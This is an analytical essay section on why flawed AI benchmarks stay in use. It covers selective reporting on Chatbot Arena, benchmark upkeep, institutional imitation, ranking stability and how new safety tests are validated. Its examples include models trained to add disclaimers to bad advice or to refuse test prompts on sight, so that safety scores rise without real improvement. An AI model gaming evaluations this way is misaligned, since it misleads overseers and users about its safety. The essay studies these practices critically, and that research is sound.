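Academic researchers also have to satisfy peer reviewers. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) traced the history of AI research up to 2021 through interviews, archives and publication data. They report that state-of-the-art benchmark results gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the major machine learning venues, though they did not guarantee it. The safest career choice was then to take the best existing method and improve its score slightly. Interviews and archives are good evidence of how this norm arose, but they don't show how many reviewers enforce it today.

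Reviewers have good reason to ask for familiar tests, because researchers who choose their own data can make their methods look better than they are. Orr and Kang give an example from the early days of pattern recognition, when Bledsoe and Browning reported 78.4% accuracy in recognising hand-printed characters. Highleyman and his colleague Kamentsky ran the same method on their shared dataset and got 19.6%. Orr and Kang compare benchmarks to the standard markings on a basketball court, which make a win in Toronto comparable with a win in New Orleans. On this view, competition requires fixed rules, and anyone who changes the test breaks the comparison with every earlier result.

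Researchers often settle on a test by accident. Highleyman and Kamentsky's dataset held 1,800 characters from 50 people, and Highleyman called it an incomplete and temporary standard. Orr and Kang describe how a dataset usually becomes established. A team picks one, perhaps because it is convenient, and builds a successful model. Reviewers and readers then expect later teams to use the same dataset. Someone who builds a better dataset still has to report results on the old one, and the new one often ends up as a supplement.

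Whether one method looks better than another can depend on which tests researchers happen to choose, which Dehghani and colleagues named the "benchmark lottery" in 2021. Suppose method A beats method B on six of ten available tests. If researchers pick one test at random, they will declare B the winner 40% of the time. If they pick three and go by the majority, they will still choose B a third of the time. If later researchers build on the winner and keep the same tests, the effect of that chance choice can last, much as the effect of the early draws does in David's urn.

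*Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should judge work by its ideas, repeats the criticism and adds that random variation between training runs can be larger than the reported gains. Desai and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that a test's scoring format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. The lottery also makes reviewers' caution more understandable, because an author who swaps a known test for a new one may have good reasons or may have found the test on which their method wins.

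The main attempt to measure how far researchers concentrate on a few datasets is *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), by Koch, Denton, Hanna and Foster. As AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) shows, they tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists usually apply to incomes, within communities working on the same task. If *x*ᵢ is the number of papers using dataset *i*, *n* is the number of datasets and *x̄* is the average number of papers per dataset, then

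*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

It is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and approaches 1 if nearly all of them use the same one.

A high *G* doesn't by itself show lock-in, however. Suppose a field has two datasets, each used in 50 papers, so *G* is 0. If researchers then publish eight new datasets and each is used in one paper, *G* rises to 0.73, even though the old datasets have lost no users and people have started to try alternatives. Showing lock-in would also require evidence that good new datasets fail to gain users. Commercial developers showed a different pattern in 2025, when most of the benchmarks in their announcements were used by only one developer. That count covers product launches rather than academic papers, so it doesn't overturn the 2021 study, but it is a reason not to assume that academic habits carry over to industry.

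Koch and Peterson conclude that benchmarks helped create a "monoculture" in which researchers neglected alternatives to deep learning. In their publication data, work on deep learning grew rapidly from 2013 while work on other methods stagnated. They also blame cheap computing power and the priorities of large technology companies. Deep learning was also more accurate, and many researchers would have moved to it under almost any test. This finding is about researchers' choice of methods, so it is only indirect evidence about why they keep particular tests.

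Early machine learning papers often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed how much data a method needed. Tables that list only accuracy have largely replaced these more informative plots. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* suggests that such tables persist partly because deep learning models are so opaque. Other researchers struggle to judge the models by reasoning about how they work, so they rely mainly on benchmark scores.

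Shared tests have also helped outsiders overturn a consensus. When DARPA held its first speech recognition contest in 1987, a statistical model that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a rule-based system, and it won decisively the following year. The contest counted correctly transcribed words and ignored meaning. People in the field knew this measure was crude, but it settled an argument that debate had not. Andrew Gordon Wilson makes a similar case for ImageNet in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023). He recalls that many researchers looked down on deep learning and started to change their minds only after it achieved striking results on a benchmark they already understood. An unfamiliar test might not have persuaded them, even if it was well designed. Wilson still wants researchers to move on to new benchmarks.

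Reviewers have much less influence over commercial developers. Koch and Peterson note that companies such as OpenAI only occasionally submit their papers for publication, and a developer can publish a system card without any journal's approval. The pressure falls mainly on academics, including those who design safeguards. A researcher with a new defence against jailbreaks will probably have to report results on the tests that earlier defences used, even if everyone involved knows those tests are flawed.

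## Who benefits when a flawed test stays in use?

A network effect can keep developers using a flawed test even when they would all prefer a better one, but some people benefit from the flawed test. A developer whose model scores well on it has a reason to keep it, and its authors may gain little from fixing it. These motives are plausible but hard to prove, because a developer who uses the test out of habit or for good reasons may report the same scores.

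### Developers can choose which scores to show

The most detailed evidence of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models on general quality, not safety. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, in which each AI model *i* has a strength πᵢ and beats model *j* with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

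In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 contests in early 2025 to identify who owned the anonymous models. They found 27 private versions from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic labs. LMArena published a score only for the version that a developer released, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that scored highest.

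Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. If each score contains a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest of *N* scores will on average exceed the true rating by

*m*(*N*) × σ,

where *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two versions, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The margins of error that Singh and colleagues report for their own models are roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a σ of about 10. A developer with ten identical versions would then gain about 15 points. Because the gain is proportional to σ, a developer that can choose its score benefits more from a noisy test than from a precise one.

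Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer can exploit noise by publishing only the higher score. With the identical copies, it would have gained four places without improving the model, at least until new votes corrected the rating.

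LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. By the formula above, the first result requires a standard deviation of 65 and the second requires 27, so they can't describe the same set-up. LMArena points out that the simulation's spread was arbitrary and didn't come from Arena data. LMArena estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

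But only the part of the gain that comes from noise shrinks. Suppose the true ratings of a developer's versions also differ, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of ten will then score about 22 points above the average, and half of that lead will last because Arena voters really do prefer the chosen version. LMArena considers this a proper use of the leaderboard, since it helps developers find their best model. Whether that model is also the best for other users depends on how closely their preferences match those of Arena voters.

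Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% and 70% of the training mix. The model's win rate against a rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the gain did not carry over. LMArena replies that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but the experiment is still some evidence that a developer can improve a model on Arena-style prompts without improving it elsewhere.

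Large developers also get more of the data that LMArena collects from its visitors. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. Old prompts are useful because some come up again. For example, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. LMArena says it shows the strongest models more often to give visitors better answers. That policy would produce much the same imbalance without any favouritism.

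The two sides also disagree about whether LMArena gave a few companies special treatment. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that only some developers knew about. LMArena says that it published its testing policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit private versions if there is capacity, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues also accept that the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large providers, which is more plausible than a plan to rig the ranking.

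LMArena did change some practices. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. By September 2025, according to its leaderboard policy (LMArena, 2025), it was recording all changes of method in a public log. But it did not promise to publish the scores of versions that developers discard. Simon Willison, who blogs about software and AI, had complained that LMArena's first reply skipped this point. He noted that the hidden scores would help outsiders see how good a company is at building useful models.

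A developer can run many public safety tests and publish only its best results, without relying on a leaderboard's rules to allow it. If two equally safe models take ten independent tests, and each model is equally likely to win any given test, each developer has a 95% chance of winning at least three. Both can then publish a table of three wins. Real tests overlap, so the true chance is probably lower. A developer of large models also benefits from safety tests whose scores rise with general ability. Neither these arguments nor the Arena study shows how often developers leave out bad safety scores.

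### Benchmark authors gain little from upkeep

For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four in industry and one at a university. Only one regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that models would soon absorb any prompt he made public, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated replacing it as recurring work. The other four had made no updates and planned none.

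The developers knew that their benchmarks would age. One had intended to maintain his, but he never learned whether anyone was using it after he put it online and presented it at a conference. The academic, who worked on mental health, said that an update would need new data that was hard for him to get. Building the first version had taken repeated group discussions and several rounds of annotation, because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm.

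Academic careers don't reward this work much either. In *More than Marketing*, a researcher told Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) that conferences will probably reject a paper that offers only a new benchmark, because it contains no new method. A corrected version of an existing benchmark is presumably even harder to publish. An author who withdraws a benchmark may also lose future citations, but the reasons Li and colleagues report are cost and a lack of incentive. Those reasons point more to neglect than to an effort to protect a flawed test.

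The participants from industry tested their own deployed systems with internal evaluations that drew on red-teaming, user logs and user feedback, rather than with published benchmarks. The one author who maintained his benchmark thought companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another participant worried that these benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

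Five interviews are too few to establish how common this is. Li and colleagues recruited most participants through their own professional networks and social media, and people may describe their work flatteringly. Even in a random sample, four non-updaters out of five would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The participants' benchmarks mostly concerned subjects such as bias, toxicity and mental health, so people who write tests for dangerous abilities may behave differently. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave, which would be hard to learn from published papers.

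### Legitimacy, imitation and audit

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that an organisation gains trust and money by adopting procedures that outsiders regard as proper, whether or not these help it do its work. But general rules often fit particular cases badly, and enforcing them strictly would get in the way of the work. Organisations avoid this conflict by decoupling the procedures from the work, which means they keep the procedures up without relying on them.

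One of their examples is the economic forecast, which can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes it. If the plan fails, managers can point to the forecast to show that they followed a prudent procedure. A safety score can do the same for a developer, or for a company that buys the model. The score can do this without being accurate, so a test may stay in use after a flaw is published, until outsiders stop regarding the test as proper.

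Meyer and Rowan expected this mainly where outsiders struggle to judge what an organisation produces. It is much harder for customers and governments to show that a school has produced a defective graduate than to inspect a car and find it defective. The safety of a general-purpose chatbot is closer to the school example, since most users never see the rare answers that matter.

Organisations can also end up with the same flawed test without trying to impress anyone. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argued that organisations in a field often become alike when each responds rationally to uncertainty. This happens partly because copying others is an easy way to decide what to do when goals are vague and the technology is poorly understood. They call this copying the mimetic process, and distinguish it from coercive pressure, for example from regulators, and normative pressure from professions. Stanford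 Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* recounts that Powell used to see colourfully dressed students go into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes.

A safety team that cannot tell which of 200 benchmarks are sound may copy the list in a rival's system card. Copying saves the team the work of choosing and exposes it to less criticism. This differs from a network effect because the team benefits even if it never compares its scores with the rival's. Good information about which tests are sound should reduce this kind of copying, whereas a network effect can persist even when everyone knows which test is better.

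In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the spread of auditing in Britain, accounting professor Michael Power argued that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they check the organisation's own systems of control. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to check, and the audit can then reassure people without telling them much. A well-known benchmark has the same attraction for an auditor of AI systems, since it leaves a clear record that the examination took place.

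Power also described the opposite of decoupling, in which people change their real work to suit the audit. AILuminate's annotators check advice for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, so a developer could raise its grade by adding disclaimers to bad advice. A flawed test kept purely for show misleads readers without changing the product, but training a model to pass that test can make the product worse.

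### How practitioners use the scores

Interviews by Hardy and colleagues provide a partial check on these theories. In September 2024, they interviewed 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked in research, eight in product and three in policy. The interviews mostly covered benchmarks in general and dealt less with safety.

Some of the answers fit decoupling well. An investor compared public benchmarking to propaganda, and a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch or cancel a product because of a benchmark. Other answers suggest imitation. A doctoral student said people use MMLU and similar tests because everyone else does. When Hardy and colleagues sorted the transcripts by theme, they found six passages in which speakers cited a benchmark's popularity as a reason for choosing it, and three in which they cited their own past use of it. In four others, speakers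 described running a benchmark because a customer had asked for it, so buyers can also keep a test in use.

But in the same transcripts, ten passages describe a decision based directly on a benchmark result, 14 describe a decision that a result influenced, and only two describe a result that had no influence. Bad scores mattered more than good ones, which rarely settled whether to launch a product. A bad score could end a project, and one participant's colleagues had worked late to replace a disappointing version before a release.

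These are counts of passages, so one talkative participant can supply several. Some of the decisions probably rested on internal benchmarks, which many participants had built for themselves. The evidence better fits a weaker form of decoupling, in which companies may still reject a model for a bad benchmark score but give little weight to a good one. If safety tests work this way, even a flawed one may catch some bad models, but a good score in a system card would reveal little about why the developer released the model.

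The interviews also fit Meyer and Rowan's expectation about products that are hard to judge. People who built speech recognition systems trusted their benchmarks because they measure the share of words a system gets wrong, which is close to what users care about. Participants working on safety found general public benchmarks unsuitable. One said his company had its own safety policy, which no public test could match.

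### The case for the developers

A company that relies on private evidence to decide on a release may have better evidence than the public test provides. Its staff can see what customers ask, add tests for new kinds of misuse as they appear and keep the prompts out of training data. One participant in Li and colleagues' study described internal evaluation as constantly adapting, while most of the published benchmarks in the study had not changed since publication. If the public test is contaminated or out of date, the company is right to ignore it when deciding on a release. It may still publish the score so that readers can compare it with older scores.

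Developers also have a reason to want accurate private tests, since a harmful release can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. This reason is weaker when the harm falls on people who are not customers or cannot trace it to the model. Outsiders have to take the quality of private tests on trust. Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking is Broken*, accept that private tests can reduce contamination, but object that whoever runs them controls access, updates and scoring. They propose their own platform, PeerBench, which would keep questions secret during testing and publish them afterwards, so critics of existing tests can also have an interest in replacing them.

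Some developers publish results that hurt them. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers disclosed the overlap between their training data and a public test, and OpenAI has publicly given up on a coding test that it helped to build. But a few examples can't show how often developers hold back bad results, and a developer loses little by dropping a test on which its rivals do equally well.

### Telling self-interest from habit

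A developer that reports a test out of habit will keep reporting it when its score gets worse, while one that reports selectively will be more likely to drop it. For public benchmarks, researchers can check which explanation fits by running the omitted tests on the released models themselves, as Desai and colleagues did with WMDP on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Suppose researchers find 100 cases in which a developer had reported a test for its previous model, and the new model did better in 60 and worse in 40. If developers reported the test again for 48 of the 60 improvements and 32 of the 40 declines, the rate is 80% for both, which suggests they repeat tests out of habit, whatever the result. If they reported 57 improvements and 16 declines, the rates are 95% and 40%, which is hard to explain unless they were selecting favorable results. These numbers are invented, but researchers could make the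 comparison using only published reports and access to the models.

Another comparison is how long developers keep using a test after criticism of it is published, since the criticism reaches them all at about the same time. If those that score well keep the test longer than those that score badly, self-interest is a likely reason. But a developer may also score well because it takes the harm the test covers seriously, and keep the test for the same reason. A company releasing its first model has no reporting habits, so if it adopts a criticised test and publishes a poor score, it is probably copying others or trying to make its results comparable.

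Selection before release is much harder to detect, because outsiders can't test unreleased versions. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's 27 private versions but couldn't see their final scores, so they don't know whether Meta released the one that scored highest. Their first recommendation to LMArena was to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, which would let outsiders check.

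## When is it reasonable to keep a flawed test?

A test can get every score wrong and still put models in the right order, so someone who only needs the order can reasonably keep it. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are useful for their rankings, which carry over from one dataset to another even though scores don't. He accepts all the familiar complaints set out in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025): fixed test sets narrow research, developers build models that exploit quirks in the data, and scores mislead people who compare machines with humans.

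### What happened when researchers rebuilt ImageNet

The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues repeated the steps that had produced ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller set of tiny pictures. For ImageNet, they took Flickr photographs from about the same time as the originals and paid online workers to pick out those showing the right object. They then tested a decade's worth of models on the new images. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

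The order of the models barely changed. On ImageNet, the former leader dropped to third place, but it and the new leader both scored 72.2%. A model's new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times its old accuracy minus 20.2 points. Because the multiplier is above 1, better models lost slightly less than worse ones. If years of tuning on the same test images had inflated the scores, the recent models should have lost the most.

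The scores were much less stable. By picking images that more workers had agreed on, Recht and colleagues could raise average accuracy by 14 points, about the full range among neural networks published after AlexNet. The original drop was also overstated, because they had matched new images to old ones by the share of workers who selected each image, and that share is a noisy measure with only about ten workers per image. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured the share again and corrected for the bias, which left 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points unexplained.

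Salaudeen and Hardt tried a harder case in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a dataset as large as ImageNet but otherwise very different, and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that a flawed test can identify the better design. However, a safety tester usually has to judge a finished model, whose developer chose the training data.

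### Language models trained on different data

The order is much less reliable when models have had different amounts of practice at the kind of question a test asks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied this with 53 language models. They fitted the equation

*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*,

where *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used to train it, *c* is the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, and *r* is the score from guessing. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After they trained all the models on the same practice questions, the lead fell to 0.5 and 0.1 points.

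The practice may have taught the older models new skills, in which case equal scores afterwards would not show equal ability before. GSM8K practice alone came to 600,000 examples. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, used a method that teaches much less. They trained each model on a single labelled example, then had it answer each test question repeatedly and rewarded answers that matched its most common one. Before this training, mathematics models that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led their base models by an average of 27%. Afterwards, the lead almost disappeared, though one group, trained on the outputs of a stronger model, kept an advantage.

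*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) ranked 61 models on 24 capability tests and compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*. If there are no ties, two tests put a share (1 + *τ*)/2 of all pairs of models in the same order. The average *τ* was 0.52, so two tests disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. After the models had equal practice for each test, the average rose to 0.76, so two tests disagreed on about an eighth. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for leading models.

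Giving every model the same practice first is a poor way to fix many safety tests. If testers trained every chatbot to refuse harmful requests before measuring how often it refuses them, they would erase the differences that matter to users, who get the chatbot as its developer released it. Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is still useful for judging whether they are ready for use. Equal practice makes more sense for tests of dangerous abilities, because someone with access to a model's weights could train it too. On a clinical diagnosis test, Wang and Heckel found that base models scored poorly at first but came close to human doctors after practice. A model could likewise look harmless on a test of weapons knowledge because it lacked practice.

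There is also direct evidence that rankings can fail on subjects related to safety. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models tests of sexism, racism and morality, then compared the models' ranks on these tests with their ranks on practical tasks. Jung and colleagues concluded that the tests do not carry over to language models.

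Combining many tests into one ranking adds another problem, which Hardt discusses in his essay. Including more models can reverse the order of two others, even if those two models' answers stay the same. Suppose model A beats model B on two of three tests, and the operator adds up each model's places, with the lowest total ranked first. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for B. If two weak models then come last on the first two tests but land between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 6 and B moves ahead.

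### Shared standards and anomalies

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave a more general reason for patience in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He argued that scientists make progress on detailed problems because they share theories, methods and model solutions, and don't have to keep arguing about foundations. This commitment also helps them notice anomalies, since only someone who knows precisely what to expect can recognise that something has gone wrong. In one of his examples, Newton's theory seemed for about sixty years to predict only half of the observed motion of the point where the moon comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but most kept it, and in 1750 Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the calculation.

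A shared benchmark can work similarly. AlexNet's lead in 2012 stood out because researchers had been measuring progress on the same photographs.

The comparison is weaker for safety tests. Newton's theory predicted a definite motion, which astronomers could compare with the sky. A safety benchmark usually makes no such prediction, so a chatbot with a measured unsafe rate of 2% can cause trouble in use without anyone seeing a conflict with its score. Researchers can notice an anomaly only by comparing the score with other evidence, such as incident reports or red-teaming. Waiting is also riskier. Astronomers could leave the moon's orbit unexplained for decades without hurting anyone, but users may be harmed while researchers work out what is wrong with a test.

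### The value of an unbroken series

Keeping the same test also lets people see change over time. Suppose a grader catches one in five unsafe answers and never flags a safe one. Over three releases, the true rate of unsafe answers from a developer's model falls from 20% to 15% to 10%, and the developer reports 4%, 3% and 2%. These figures are far too low, but they correctly show the decline. If the developer had switched to a perfect grader for the third release, it would have reported 4%, 3% and 10%, and readers would have thought the model had become much worse.

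This is a good reason to avoid an abrupt switch, but only a weak reason never to switch. The developer can run both graders on the third model and, if the old one reports 2% and the new one 10%, multiply the earlier figures by five. The conversion assumes that the old grader always missed the same share of unsafe answers, which is easier to check if the older models are still available. It also takes work, in addition to the effort of getting everyone to switch at the same time.

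A series of results can also mislead when the test stays the same. Suppose a model's true unsafe rate stays at 10% over three releases, but training teaches the second release to refuse 20% of the test prompts on sight and the third to refuse half. With a perfect grader, the developer would report unsafe rates of 10%, 8% and 5%, even though ordinary users would be no safer. ImageNet mostly avoided this problem because its models did not train on the test images. Language models often train on test items, as happened with the programming test HumanEval. A worse result than the previous model's on a leaked test is still a warning, though, because the leak should have made the test easier.

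### Is a weak public test better than none?

A developer that has to publish its results on even a poor test risks some embarrassment. Interviews by Hardy and colleagues suggest that people reject models for bad benchmark scores but give little weight to good ones. If the same is true of safety scores, a weak test can remove some bad models while doing little harm.

The argument for keeping a flawed test depends on how people react when a model passes. As an invented example, suppose 20 of 100 models are unsafe, a weak public test exposes half of the unsafe ones, and buyers' own checks expose 60% of those that reach them. With no public test, buyers catch 12 unsafe models and 8 get through. With the public test, if buyers keep checking, the test removes 10, buyers catch 6 of the rest, and 4 get through. But if buyers trust the public result and stop checking, 10 get through, 2 more than with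 no public test.

A weak test can also make the product worse if developers train a model to pass it, for example by teaching it to add disclaimers to bad advice. A weak test should often be compared with a better test rather than with no test, because the money and attention spent on it might have gone to a better one. A weak public test is easiest to defend when nothing better exists and nobody treats a pass as proof of safety.

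### Why the right order can still lead to the wrong decision

A release decision usually depends on how often a model gives unsafe answers, as well as on how it ranks against other models. Suppose model A gives unsafe answers to 10% of prompts and model B to 20%. The grader that catches one in five unsafe answers would report rates of 2% and 4%, which correctly rank A as safer. But if the release limit is 5%, both models pass, even though A's true rate is twice the limit and B's is four times the limit.

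Rearranging the formula for the reported rate shows why order and level come apart:

*r* = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *t*.

If the grader's sensitivity *s* is larger than its false-alarm rate *f* and both are the same for every model, a model with a higher true rate *t* always gets a higher reported rate *r*. Apart from random error, the test then ranks models correctly no matter how bad the grader is, but the reported rates are accurate only if the grader is perfect or its errors happen to cancel out.

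The same thing happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. Three of the models that Recht and colleagues tested scored 82.9%, 78.3% and 77.1% on the original images, but 72.2%, 67.0% and 65.3% on the new ones. If the required accuracy had been 75%, all three would have passed on the original images and failed on the new ones.

Even the ranking is reliable only if the grader catches about the same share of each model's harmful answers. If B buries its harmful advice in long, polite answers, the grader might catch only 8% of them. B's reported rate would then be 1.6%, and it would look safer than A even though it gives harmful advice twice as often.

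A regulator that knew the grader's sensitivity could correct for it by lowering the limit on the reported rate from 5% to 1%, but the test would have to be larger. With a perfect grader, about 60 prompts with no unsafe answers are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 5%. With this grader, which misses four in five unsafe answers, it takes about 300 prompts with no flagged answers. Annotators would also have to repeat their hand-labelling whenever new models start writing differently.

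Even an accurate level would not be enough to make the decision. Freiesleben and Zezulka list further conditions for basing a decision on a score, including that the decision rule reflects the real drawbacks and benefits, is fair to different groups and does not harm the wider system. If a chatbot gets a million risky requests a day and answers 3% of them unsafely, it gives 30,000 unsafe answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the answers contain and who receives them.

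Some release decisions only require comparing two models. If a company has used one model for a year without serious harm, it may be enough to show that the replacement is safer. This works best when the two models have similar abilities and uses, since an unsafe answer from a more capable model can do more damage. The year must also have been long enough for rare harms to appear.

### Which flaws spoil which uses

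Besides ranking models and deciding on releases, people use safety tests for regression checks and as minimum floors. A regression check reruns an old test on a new version of a model to see whether a known problem has come back. A minimum floor rules out the worst models, but passing it does not count as evidence that a model is safe.

| Flaw | Ranking | Regression check | Minimum floor | Release decision |
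|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader misses the same unknown share of unsafe answers for every model | Works | Works | Works, but too lenient | Fails |
| Grader's errors differ between models | Fails | Fails if the new version writes differently | Unreliable | Fails |
| Models have trained on test items | Fails if exposure differs | Only a worse result is informative | Only a failure is informative | Fails |
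| Top models all score near the ceiling | Fails among those models | Works | Works | Depends on how hard and realistic the prompts are |
| Prompts differ from real requests | Works only if the order holds for real requests | Works for the problems covered | Works for the problems covered | Fails |
| Score mainly reflects general ability | Fails as a ranking of safety | Unreliable | Unreliable | Fails |

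A grader that misses many unsafe answers can still be used to enforce a safety floor if it never flags safe ones. A model with a reported unsafe rate above 5% then almost certainly has a true rate above 5%, provided the test is large enough. But if the grader catches only one in five unsafe answers, a model that passes could have a true rate of up to 25%, so the floor excludes only very unsafe models. A grader with many false alarms, such as AILuminate's, may fail models that are safe.

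WMDP has a similar asymmetry. A model that answers most of the questions correctly very probably has the knowledge being tested, so a high score is a good reason to examine the model more closely before releasing it. A low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge, because the model may have refused to answer.

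## How can a new test be judged if the old one sets the criteria?

Researchers usually judge a new test by whether its results agree with the old one's, even when its designers built it because they think the old one is wrong. Social scientists call this kind of check convergent validity, and they look for a strong correlation between the new measure and an established one that has already passed checks of its own. Desai and colleagues point out that few if any AI benchmarks have passed such checks, so researchers can only compare a new benchmark with one that may itself be invalid.

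### How agreement can reward a shared bias

Suppose every model has a true level of safety, *T*, and a trait *B* that raises its test scores without making it safer, such as sounding polite. Across models, *T* and *B* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Each test adds its own random noise with a variance of 0.25. The incumbent and challenger A both measure *T* + *B*, while challenger C measures *T* alone.

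The correlation between two measures is the variance they share, divided by the product of their standard deviations. The incumbent and A each have a variance of 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, so each has a standard deviation of 1.5. C has a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118.

| Comparison | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A with the incumbent | 2 / (1.5 × 1.5) | 0.89 |
| A with the truth | 1 / (1.5 × 1) | 0.67 |
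| C with the incumbent | 1 / (1.118 × 1.5) | 0.60 |
| C with the truth | 1 / (1.118 × 1) | 0.89 |

A committee that prefers the challenger closest to the incumbent will choose A, which repeats the old bias, and reject C. Even a test that measured *T* without error would correlate with the incumbent at only 0.67, which is the incumbent's own correlation with *T*. These two figures are always equal, so a perfect replacement will look worse when the incumbent is less accurate.

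Checking whether each test gives repeatable results would not help, because a stable bias makes a test more repeatable. Two independently built copies of A would correlate at 0.89, but two copies of C would correlate at only 0.80.

Disagreeing with the incumbent doesn't prove that a new test is good either. A test that measured only *B* would be useless for judging safety, but it would correlate with the incumbent at 0.60, exactly as C does. The committee needs other evidence to distinguish that test from C.

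### Advice from the history of science

Scientists choosing between theories have a similar problem. Kuhn's *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977) names five qualities they look for: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness (leading to new findings). Kuhn thought that scientists share these criteria but can reasonably apply them differently, and that the criteria often conflict. For example, the oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble each other more than their ores do. Chemists could reasonably disagree about which success mattered more.

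Consistency tends to favour whatever is already accepted. A moving earth contradicted the physics of Copernicus's time, which explained how stones fall and how water pumps work. His system was also no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Requiring a new safety test to fit existing scores is a demand for consistency, and C would not meet it.

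Fruitfulness, or how much a test helps people discover, is a more useful criterion here because it does not depend on the old test. If people using the new test find a dangerous failure that the old one missed, and others can reproduce it, they have evidence for the new test regardless of how closely its results correlate with the old one's. But people have to use the new test before they can discover anything with it, just as Kepler had to adopt Copernicus's system before he could improve it.

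The philosopher Samir Okasha went further than Kuhn and argued that such criteria cannot determine a choice. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that he borrowed Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result best known from voting theory. Suppose three tests rank X, Y, Z on accuracy, Y, Z, X on scope, and Z, X, Y on simplicity. X then beats Y on two of the three criteria, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so no test wins overall. The theorem applies only to three or more options, so it doesn't affect a choice between one incumbent and one challenger. A committee can also avoid the problem by agreeing on how much better each test is on each criterion and how much each criterion counts, though Kuhn would expect its members to disagree about that.

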